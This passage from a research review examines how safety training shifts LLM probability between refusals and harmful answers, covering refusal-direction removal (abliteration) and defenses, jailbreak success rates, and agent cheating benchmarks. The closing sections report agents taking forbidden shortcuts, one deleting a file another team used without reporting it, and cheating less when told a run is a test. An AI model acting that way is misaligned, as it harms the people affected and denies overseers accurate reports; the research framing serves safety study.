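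The similarities are hard to interpret because most of the directions come from subtracting the same average over harmless requests. Even if three averages were unrelated, equally far from a common center and at right angles to one another, subtracting one of them from the other two would give directions with a similarity of 0.5. The interventions are more informative. Adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with nearly the same trade-off between the two, so all of them worked like a single control. They differed in the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information.

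Removing directions had more selective effects. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of requests in four categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals broadly.

Redundant refusal mechanisms make it harder to infer how probable harmful answers are. If removing one direction doesn't produce them, another mechanism may still be suppressing them, so the result doesn't show that they are absent or especially rare. Removing several directions can produce harmful answers, but it also moves the model further from the original, so its answers need more reweighting to estimate their original probability.

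### Recognizing harm and refusing it

The decision to refuse also seems to be separate from the model's recognition of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of the instruction.

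*HARC* (2026) explains that the harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction from the tokens between the instruction and the answer. Its proposed method trains models to link the two directions more tightly.

An earlier experiment used a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), adding a refusal vector made seven models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Adding it only when the activations matched a harmfulness pattern raised refusals of harmful requests and left refusals of harmless ones largely unchanged. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that in ordinary use, too, a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

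Further training can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even though its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 138 versions of aligned models after further training on harmless data of the kind a business customer might supply. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with under greedy decoding rose by at least 10 percentage points. Simple classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using the original models' activations. The same classifiers, unchanged, could still separate them in the retrained models.

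Ordinary training that was not intended to change refusals moved probability from refusals to harmful answers, while the models still detected that the requests were harmful. This supports a separation between detecting harm and deciding to refuse more strongly than removing a direction by hand does.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that training on harmful data reduced the probability of a refusing opening in five models from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The training also rotated the directions associated with harmfulness by 54.4 degrees on average. A protective method called SafeHold limited the rotation to 20.4 degrees during the same kind of training and left the probability of a refusing opening between 0.34 and 0.77. These probabilities directly measure the models' output distributions, but only for the openings of answers, so they can't show how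 much of the lost refusal probability went to answers that were harmful to the end.

### Models trained to resist removal

If refusal depends on one direction, developers can try to train a model that refuses without it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a case where adversarial training against removal of the direction cut the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53 to 10 percent. But it also reports that several defenses against harmful fine-tuning offered little protection against removal.

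*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains three models on longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more tokens. The training set combines 4,289 harmful requests with 5,711 ordinary ones. Removing the refusal direction then lowered refusal rates by at most 10 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in the models without this training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) suppresses all the refusal directions found so far during training and rewards the model for refusing anyway, so the model has to develop a new mechanism each time.

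Such resistance does not prove that harmful answers have become rarer in the unaltered model. A model with three refusal mechanisms may keep the same harmful continuations as a model with one. The total probability of those continuations under plain sampling could be lower, because more mechanisms push toward refusal, or unchanged, because the first mechanism already determined the outcome in almost every case.

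*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) uses decoy directions to protect a finished model without retraining it. If the decoys lead an attacker to remove the wrong direction, the attack fails, but its failure doesn't show how probable the model's harmful answers are. Finding where those answers lie in the model's distribution still requires repeated sampling, as it does for any other model.

### Do base models already refuse?

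Safety training could either create the decision to refuse or strengthen one already present in the base model. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, using greedy decoding. The base models refused 48 percent on average and the chat versions 90 percent. Both refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals were not just a general failure to answer.

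In two of the three families, the base and chat models also seemed to refuse by the same mechanism. Removing the chat versions' refusal directions from the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B almost eliminated the base models' refusals. Arditi and colleagues had also found that, in base models, harmful and harmless requests already differ along the chat model's refusal direction. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that in four Qwen3 base models, single neurons associated with refusal separated harmful from harmless requests before any alignment training.

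LLaMA 1 7B was different. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the refusal direction did not stop the refusals. They were often short and blunt, and steering the model with its own direction often produced statements that it did not understand or could not help. In Vicuna, the chat version, removing Vicuna's own direction suppressed refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not.

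*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) calls this second kind of test forward transfer, from the base model to the trained one. It checks more directly whether training reused an old mechanism, because a base direction that works in the chat model would show that the chat model still relies on it. A chat direction that works in the base model shows only that the base model had something similar. This evidence suggests that Vicuna's training added something new, though Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could account for some of the difference.

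Meta collected LLaMA 1's web data before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so copied chatbot refusals are unlikely to explain its behavior. The newer models' pretraining data, however, may contain many such refusals. In the discussion under the article, readers pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data and that Qwen2, the successor to one of the tested models, had been trained partly on synthetic text and instruction data.

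A follow-up check there tested Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text. It refused 13 percent of harmful requests with a bare prompt and 100 percent when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of those refusals were claims of being unable to help. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the character the prompt suggests. One commenter guessed that a "henchman" would refuse less often than an "assistant".

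Some developers now put refusals into pretraining deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text. On a test for base models, adding these reflections reduced the attack success rate from 9.89 percent to 2.92 percent, and another version of the method reduced it to 1.01 percent.

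For such models, comparing the base and aligned versions measures only the last part of safety training. If the base model already gives most of its probability to refusals, later training will seem to change little, even if the full process has moved a lot of probability away from harmful answers.

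## Does safety training shift probability or lower entropy?

The mass-shift and lower-entropy accounts of safety training sound like rivals, but both can be true of the same model, because moving probability from one kind of answer to another usually changes the entropy too. A standard identity separates the two effects. Suppose that every answer to a harmful request either complies or refuses, and let c be the total probability of the compliant answers. Then:

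total entropy = entropy of the choice + c × (entropy within compliance) + (1 − c) × (entropy within refusal)

The entropy of the choice, −c log c − (1 − c) log (1 − c), measures the uncertainty about whether the model will comply. The other two terms measure the uncertainty about wording once that choice is made. A pure mass shift changes c but not the distribution within either group, while pure narrowing reduces the entropy within one or both groups without changing c.

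### An entropy drop without narrowing

An invented example shows how easily a shift in probability can be mistaken for a reduction in entropy. Suppose that compliant answers have an entropy of 60 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) and refusals 10, and that all answers within a group are equally likely. There are then about 10²⁶ compliant answers and 22,000 refusals. Compliant answers would realistically outnumber refusals, since there are many more ways to explain a fraud than to decline to explain it.

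If a base model complies with probability 0.9, its total entropy is 0.3 + 54 + 1, or about 55 nats. If training only lowers that probability to 0.001, the total drops to about 10 nats, although every answer keeps the same share of its group. Someone who measured only the total entropy would see it fall by four fifths and might conclude that training had narrowed the distribution.

The result also depends on whether one measures entropy per token or over the whole response. Suppose compliant answers are 300 tokens long and refusals are 20. Compliance then has 0.2 nats per token and refusal has 0.5, so the same shift in probability mass raises the average per-token entropy from 0.23 to 0.5 nats. The branching factor rises from about 1.26 to 1.65, while the total entropy falls sharply.

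### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

Sharpening a distribution can make refusals less likely. Suppose the same model, before training and with c at 0.9, begins all compliant answers with one token and all refusals with another. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between these two tokens, so the odds of complying rise from 9 to 81 and the probability from 0.9 to 0.988. If the options for each later token are equally likely, the lower temperature doesn't change their probabilities. The model therefore becomes more harmful without any next-token distribution becoming wider. Its total entropy also rises, from about 55 to 59 nats, because more of the probability goes to compliant answers, which are more varied than refusals.

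Now square the probability of every complete answer instead, and rescale so that the results add up to 1. Before squaring, each refusal has a probability of about 5 in a million, and each compliant answer about 8 in 10²⁷. Squaring punishes the second group far more:

new odds of complying = (0.9 / 0.1)² × e^(10 − 60) ≈ 2 in 10²⁰

The model now almost always refuses. Both operations use the same exponent, but one makes harmful outputs more likely and the other nearly eliminates them.

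The even spread within each group simplifies the arithmetic, but the contrast doesn't depend on it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that low-temperature sampling does not draw from the power distribution, which is obtained by raising whole-sequence probabilities to a power. The power distribution favors tokens with a few likely continuations, while low-temperature sampling favors tokens with many unlikely ones. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) expresses the difference using the Rényi entropy of what follows each token, a variant of ordinary entropy with an adjustable weighting of likely outcomes. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) shows that the two distributions can have almost no overlap even for texts of two tokens.

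The claim that safety training works by sharpening is therefore incomplete. It leaves out whether training sharpens the distribution over tokens or over whole answers, and whether refusals were already the more concentrated group before training.

### Narrowing on harmless tasks

The best evidence that alignment narrows distributions comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 50 sampled answers per prompt. They found that alignment reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall and much more at the start of answers, in some cases from about 12 to 1.2.

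Their main tasks were knowledge questions, news articles, stories, texts that had to avoid banned words, and continuations of random strings. A model has little reason to refuse any of these, so a shift toward refusals cannot explain the reduction, but a shift of probability between other kinds of output might. For example, given a story plot, a base model may continue with a story, a review or the rest of a web page, while an aligned model writes a story. The entropy identity applies when outputs are grouped by type of text, just as it does when they are grouped into compliance and refusal.

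Yang and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind. To test it, they had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers and let the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supply a single word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor then dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on knowledge questions. A few words in the style of an aligned model were evidently enough to steer the base model into a narrow range of continuations that it could already produce. The test is partly confounded, because the small model supplied words where the large one was least certain, which is also where entropy could fall the most.

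Some of the narrowing is unrelated to alignment, since the branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer even in base models. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model's first 30 or 60 tokens with random ones, the branching factor jumped, then generally declined again as the model generated more text. Alignment lowers the starting level and speeds up the early decline.

The size of the effect varies widely. It was about tenfold for random strings, but on science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.35 for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and 1.31 for its aligned version. Yang and colleagues caution that the lower temperature itself compresses such differences. The branching factor is also an average, so it doesn't show where in an answer the choices occur. Yang and colleagues compare two sets of two-token answers, one with two options at each step and the other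 with four options at the first step and one at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2, but in the second set the first token determines the whole answer.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which models had to choose evenly among equally good options. More than 94 percent of calls returned the same option. For some targets, the top option outscored its rival by more than 14 nats, which means odds of more than a million to one. A temperature of 2 would only reduce those odds to about 1,100 to one. Comparisons with base models suggested that instruction training was the cause.

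This is real narrowing within a group, since nothing in the request makes one option better than another. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which reviews such work, reports that the collapse widens at every stage of training after pretraining. The proposed causes it lists are a bias toward typical text in the human preferences used for training and a sharpening of what the model already favored. The evidence so far covers only requests where neither option is harmful.

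### What a reward and a penalty do

Reward training, the stage in which developers most directly teach a model what to prefer, has a known ideal outcome. The model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training raises the average reward. A penalty keeps the new model close to a reference model, usually the one from the previous stage. The objective is:

average reward − β × D(new‖reference)

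D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here taken over complete answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. At the best distribution, no small transfer of probability between answers can improve the objective. This requires r − β log(new/reference) to be the same for every answer, where r is the answer's reward. Solving for the new probability gives:

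new probability = reference probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is a refusal, the optimum therefore only shifts probability between refusals and other answers, and the entropy within each group stays the same. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same result for correct and incorrect answers. When the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by exactly 1/β.

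The formula also gives the reward gap needed to make compliance rare. Reducing the probability of compliance from 0.9 to one in a million lowers its log-odds from about 2.2 to about −13.8, a difference of 16, so refusals must receive about 16β more reward than compliant answers. With β at 0.1, a gap of 1.6 is enough. Each further tenfold reduction requires only another 2.3β, but no finite gap brings the probability to zero.

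By this last property, if the reference gives every option some probability, the optimum does too, but it can still give one answer 99.9999 percent of the probability. Most people would say such a model has collapsed. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the property that the model cannot collapse onto a few outputs, which is true only in the sense that no probability becomes exactly zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better description, in which maximizing average reward pushes the model toward collapse and the penalty only opposes that pressure. The outcome therefore depends on how developers set β.

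The KL penalty favors a mass shift over narrowing. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence in the same way as the entropy, into a term for the choice between good and bad answers and terms for changes within each group. In the invented example, moving compliance from 0.9 to 0.001 adds 2.3 nats of divergence. Collapsing the 22,000 refusals into a single text would add another 10. Nothing in training offsets that extra penalty unless the reward is higher for particular refusals.

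Reward models often favor particular refusals, such as polite ones. With β at 0.1, if one refusal scores 0.5 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows about 150-fold. The same formula then both shifts probability toward refusals and lowers entropy among them. The relative size of the two effects depends on how the reward gap between refusing and complying compares with the gaps among refusals.

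Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. In its plain form, this stage has neither a reward nor a KL penalty, and it often narrows the model's outputs more than later stages do. In story writing, Yang and colleagues found that it cut the branching factor of OLMo-2 7B by 42.3 percent, compared with 20.5 percent for the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In another family of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and two kinds of preference training each lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17. OLMo-2 13B showed the opposite order, with supervised fine-tuning cutting the branching factor by 14.9 percent and DPO by 25.6 percent.

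Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that any preference-aligned model can be written in this form, even if its developers used no explicit reward. The implied reward is, up to a constant, β times the log of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The formula therefore fits a model whose distribution narrowed drastically as well as one that only shifted probability mass, so the fit is not evidence of what training did. The formula is informative only when the reward is known in advance, and then only to the extent that training gets close to the optimum.

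### Rewarding confidence

Suppose the reward for each answer is the model's own confidence, measured as the log of the answer's probability under the reference model. The formula then gives the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is the whole-answer sharpening described above. If refusals are the more concentrated group, this reward should make them dominate even if no one labels any answer as safe.

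Shen and colleagues tried a closely related idea in a method they call Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning. The model writes four answers to each of 15,000 unlabeled prompts, and the reward for each answer is the negative of its average per-token entropy. Training then raises the probability of answers whose reward is above their group's average. Because the reward is averaged over tokens, a refusal doesn't score higher just for being short.

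The table's entropy columns come from 1,000 jailbreak attempts on each aligned model before this training. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that the models did not comply with, averaged over 20 attack methods.

| Model | Entropy per token, refusals | Entropy per token, harmful answers | Fended off before | Fended off after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
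| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

The control experiments show convincingly that confidence carried a usable signal. When Shen and colleagues rewarded high entropy instead, the share for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 72.1 percent, while random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2 percent. The gain over ordinary methods was smaller than the comparison with the untrained models suggests, since DPO with labeled pairs reached 96.0 to 98.2 percent. However, DPO lowered the models' ratings in general conversation more than their method did.

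The experiment doesn't show that low entropy makes a model safe. The entropy of the models' answers fell during training, but part of that fall must come from the models refusing more often, because refusals had lower entropy from the start. Shen and colleagues don't report how the entropy within refusals changed. They also measured only models that were already aligned, so we can't tell whether safety training created the gap they found between refusals and harmful answers.

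The signal also misranks many individual answers. The gaps are 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations, so if the entropies are roughly normally distributed, a random harmful answer is more confident than a random refusal in about 24 to 34 percent of pairs. The method works because refusals are more confident on average and because these models refuse often enough for there to be refusals to reward. If a model complies with a request nine times in ten, all four of its answers will comply about two times in three, and the reward will go to the most confident of them.

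The trained Qwen models resisted only 71 to 89 percent of attempts by an attack that uses random search to adapt its prompt to the model, although the Llama models resisted all of them. As training went on, the models sometimes refused harmless questions and scored lower in mathematics, so Shen and colleagues stopped after 30 updates.

Lowering the weight of the KL penalty, β, made the model more resistant to attacks, as expected from the formula. The model resisted 93.6 percent of attacks with β at 0.01, 99.1 percent at 0.001, and 99.7 percent at 0.0001. However, the weakest penalty also lowered its scores by 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a programming test. A confidence reward applies to every prompt, so a model with a weak KL penalty also learns to give unhelpful answers with confidence.

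Shen and colleagues attribute the low entropy of refusals to safety training that makes the model practice a small set of stock refusals. If safety depended on that low entropy, removing the stock refusals from the training data should make the model less safe. Kim and Kim (2026) removed them in *Refuse without Refusal*. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. In one version, the safety answers opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons. In another, they gave only the reasons, for example that counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties.

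Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, whether it was trained with stock refusals or on reasons alone. On a second set, the version trained on reasons alone complied with 6 percent and the version trained with stock refusals with 2 percent. The two were about equally safe against jailbreak prompts, with average compliance rates of 20 and 21 percent. They differed more on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one test of such requests, the version trained with stock refusals answered 39 percent and the version trained on reasons alone answered 71 percent.

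Kim and Kim did not measure entropy, and because they used greedy decoding, they could have missed a difference in rare harmful answers. A reason tailored to the request can also be quite predictable once the request is known. Still, their result fits the mass-shift account better. Training has to move probability away from harmful answers, and it can apparently do so without concentrating that probability on a few phrases. The stock phrases mostly seem to make models refuse too much.

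### Entropy after harmful training

If safety training lowers the entropy of a model's outputs, harmful training might raise it again. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model, and an aligned model further trained on insecure code. Earlier work had shown that such training can make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Giordani argues that it erodes the earlier alignment and lets the base model's behavior return, rather than creating new behavior.

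The main example is a single exchange in which the model, asked for a wish, expresses a desire to kill dangerous people. The aligned model gave this answer a much lower probability than the other two did. An appendix reports averages over 400 examples from each of nine datasets, four of which are in the table. The table gives the log probability of the whole answer and the entropy averaged over its tokens.

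| Answers | Log probability: base, aligned, insecure | Entropy: base, aligned, insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions (Alpaca) | −95, −124, −82 | 1.98, 1.11, 1.38 |
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | −43, −77, −34 | 2.19, 1.14, 1.40 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | −171, −235, −165 | 1.48, 1.14, 1.25 |
| Subtly insulting replies | −115, −187, −101 | 2.11, 1.30, 1.60 |

Alignment lowered the log probability of the harmful answers in the third row by 64 units. With natural logarithms, this makes a typical one about 10²⁸ times less likely. It also lowered the log probability of the harmless Alpaca answers by 29 units, making them about 3 trillion times less likely, even though the training did not target harmless content such as advice on staying healthy. The drop in harmful answers therefore doesn't show by itself that alignment removed harm specifically. Giordani acknowledges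 that the pattern hardly differs between harmless and harmful data.

The most likely explanation is a difference in style. People or other models wrote all these answers, and the aligned model has a strong style of its own and would phrase almost any of them differently. Its entropy therefore falls, along with the probability it assigns to other writers' texts. This supports a general narrowing but provides little evidence about a specific shift away from harm. The probability of a fixed harmful text can fall sharply while the total probability of harmful answers stays the same, if the model now words those answers in its own style.

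After training on insecure code, entropy rose again in all nine datasets but stayed below the base model's, while the probability of the answers mostly returned to the base model's level or went above it. These results fit Giordani's erosion thesis, but they fit equally well with a loosening of style in both harmless and harmful text.

Comparing the probabilities of refusals and harmful answers to the same requests would be more telling. If training on insecure code moved probability from refusals to harmful answers, refusals should become less likely as harmful answers become more likely. Giordani used such refusals to compare patterns in the model's activations but did not include them in the table of probabilities.

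### The argument that harm must survive

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) argues on statistical grounds that alignment cannot remove harmful answers. It divides a prompt into a concept, such as a particular crime, and a query, the wording around it. A model that imitates its training text well will also imitate the harmful text in it. Reward training then uses that model as its reference, and the KL penalty ensures that every harmful answer the reference model can give remains possible in the new model.

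This first step follows from the formula, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that training can still push the probability of those answers close to zero.

Their theorem goes further and claims that an attacker can probably find a query that brings the harmful answers back. It rests on three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, whatever the query.
- The aligned model's possible answers are nearly all meaningful ones, harmful or safe, and alignment has not eliminated the harmful ones.
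- By rewording the query, the attacker can move the output distribution a limited distance toward harm.

A model counts as jailbroken when its harmful mass reaches a chosen threshold. The theorem then has this form:

chance of a successful attack ≥ 1 − γ × V

V bounds the fraction of all conceivable output distributions that would remain safe even after the attacker's push. The factor γ is the highest density of trained models in that safe region, relative to an even spread over all conceivable distributions. A dangerous request usually has many more possible harmful answers than safe ones, so most conceivable distributions assign a large probability to harmful answers, and V is tiny.

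A small V supports the argument only if γ is not correspondingly large, and safety training is meant to make γ large. If training puts every model inside the safe region, γ is at least 1/V, and the theorem guarantees only that the probability of an attack is at least zero. Su and colleagues state the condition that the models must not be concentrated in an extremely safe area. The theorem cannot show whether they are, so that has to be measured.

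The number of possible answers is a poor guide to their probability. In the invented example, compliant answers outnumber refusals by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, yet their total probability after the mass shift is only 0.001. The second assumption also assumes much of what is in question. Su and colleagues support it by citing Huang, Gupta and colleagues, who found that changing decoding settings brings out harmful answers. That is good evidence that harmful answers remained in those models, but it doesn't show that every form of alignment must leave them there.

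Based on this analysis, Su and colleagues propose computing the KL penalty for harmful prompts against the reference model's answers to a safer version of the prompt, which begins with an instruction to follow ethical standards. This should help because, under the formula, if the instruction makes the reference model's odds of complying ten times lower, the odds at the optimum are also ten times lower for the same reward. The penalty then pulls the model toward refusals on harmful prompts while still protecting its ordinary abilities elsewhere.

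They tested the change with DPO on an openly available model. On plain requests from the HarmBench test suite, the attack success rate was 32.3 percent before preference training, 27.5 percent after ordinary DPO and 23.5 percent after the modified version. The average rate across plain requests and ten attack methods fell from 44.5 percent to 42.0 percent with ordinary DPO and to 37.0 percent with the modified version. A general helpfulness score rose from 6.3 to 6.8 with ordinary DPO and to 6.6 with the modified version.

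All these answers came from greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, so the figures show how often that path led to harm. After both rounds of training, about a quarter of the plain requests still got harmful answers. Those answers appear without a lucky sample, so they are not remnants in the tail that the penalty failed to erase.

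## When the harmful answer is the most likely one

When a safety-trained model treats a request as harmful, refusals usually take most of the probability and harmful answers share the rest. This depends on the model having learned to refuse such requests. Dimino and colleagues' prompts about financial misconduct read like ordinary work and drew harmful answers more than half the time, even under greedy decoding. Other harms arise in conversations and tasks that no developer would want a model to refuse, and in those a harmful answer can be the usual one.

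### Confident errors, flattery and bias

A question about an obscure fact gives a model no reason to refuse, but a wrong answer that sounds certain can do harm. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from three weeks earlier, reports 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

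The rate leaves out every question a model gets right, so it overstates how often users get a false answer. A model that gets half of all questions right and guesses wrong on 59 percent of the rest gives false answers about 30 percent of the time. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on this test, so the questions it fails are probably harder than those a weaker model fails.

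When GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a false answer more often than it answers "I don't know." Its false answers, taken together, are therefore in the high-probability center, though any one of them may still be less likely than "I don't know."

The pattern of an unlikely opening followed by a likely continuation doesn't fit these errors well. A false answer can start with the same words as a true one and differ only at the name or date.

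The gap between 4 and 59 percent suggests that training can greatly reduce guessing. Developers can make a model more or less likely to admit ignorance instead of guessing, much as they can make it more or less likely to refuse instead of giving harmful instructions. For a model like Gemini 4 Argon, which guesses on 4 percent of the questions it fails, guessing is already close to the low-probability tail.

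Models haven't learned to refuse to flatter users, either. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI security company, gives Gemini 4 Hydrogen a rate of 17.0 percent for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and 30.7 percent for dark patterns, which are manipulative ways of steering users. A single jailbreak attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Gemini 4 Neon. The tests and models are too different for an exact comparison, but the harm that models have learned to refuse was rarer, even when testers were trying to elicit it.

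Bias is harder to locate in the tail or the center because often no single answer is biased. Suppose a model suggests engineering to boys with probability 0.6 and to girls with probability 0.4, in response to otherwise identical questions. Each suggestion is harmless by itself, so a judge who read the answers one at a time would put the total probability of harmful answers at zero. The harm is in the difference between the two output distributions, and it involves only likely answers. Greedy decoding can increase that difference. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, with nursing as the only alternative, greedy decoding would suggest engineering to every boy and nursing to every girl.

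### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a command line. An agent that cheats has usually accepted a legitimate task, so the harmful choice comes partway through its work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules.

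On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table shows the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios, for eight of the models.

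| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

AISI looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, where agents may attack only certain targets. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. A Chinese news report on the study, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), gives rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model that monitored the runs may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and suggests that the rate depends heavily on how developers train each model.

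OpenAI tested its models on tasks that are difficult or impossible to complete within the agent's permissions. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

### What a rate over many tasks leaves open

A rate over many tasks is not the probability of cheating on any one of them. If an agent cheats on task i with probability pᵢ, its expected rate over n tasks is the average:

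rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A 50 percent cheating rate can mean that the agent cheats half the time on every task, or that it nearly always cheats on half the tasks and almost never on the others. In the first case, a user who can recognize cheating can run the task again, and three attempts will include at least one honest run 87.5 percent of the time. In the second case, repeating a task that triggers cheating rarely helps, and neither does lowering the temperature.

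Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two cases. If a tester runs each task twice, the expected share of tasks on which both runs cheat is:

share with two cheating runs = rate² + variance of the pᵢ

If every task is at 0.5, the variance is zero and the share is 25 percent. The share rises to close to 50 percent if half the tasks are near 1 and half are near 0.

We can infer some results for individual scenarios from Gray Swan's averages, even without a breakdown. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 62.8 percent over 25 scenarios, so it must have cheated in more than half of its runs in at least seven of them. Grok 4.7 must have done so in at least one. The low averages are more ambiguous. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent could reflect a small risk in every scenario, or cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others.

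Faisal writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed the system "in 62.8% of scenarios", which would be 15.7 of the 25. The figure is the percentage of runs, and the model could have cheated in at least one run of 16 to 25 scenarios.

Five runs per variant are enough to recognize the extremes. An agent that cheats with probability 0.5 will cheat in all five runs only 3 percent of the time, so cheating in every run suggests a higher probability. Rare cheating is easy to miss, since an agent that cheats with probability 0.1 will not cheat in any of the five runs 59 percent of the time.

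peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives a breakdown for Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark still in development. The model cheated in about 10 percent of runs overall, but only two environments had a substantial number of cheating runs, and the rate was close to zero in almost all the others. The average therefore describes hardly any of the environments. The choice of tasks also affects the average a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30 percent of runs on this benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test.

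In one environment where Fable 5.2 cheated, adding a line that described the environment as part of a test of agents' behavior lowered its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, tests that a model can recognize as tests may underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

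### One task, many runs

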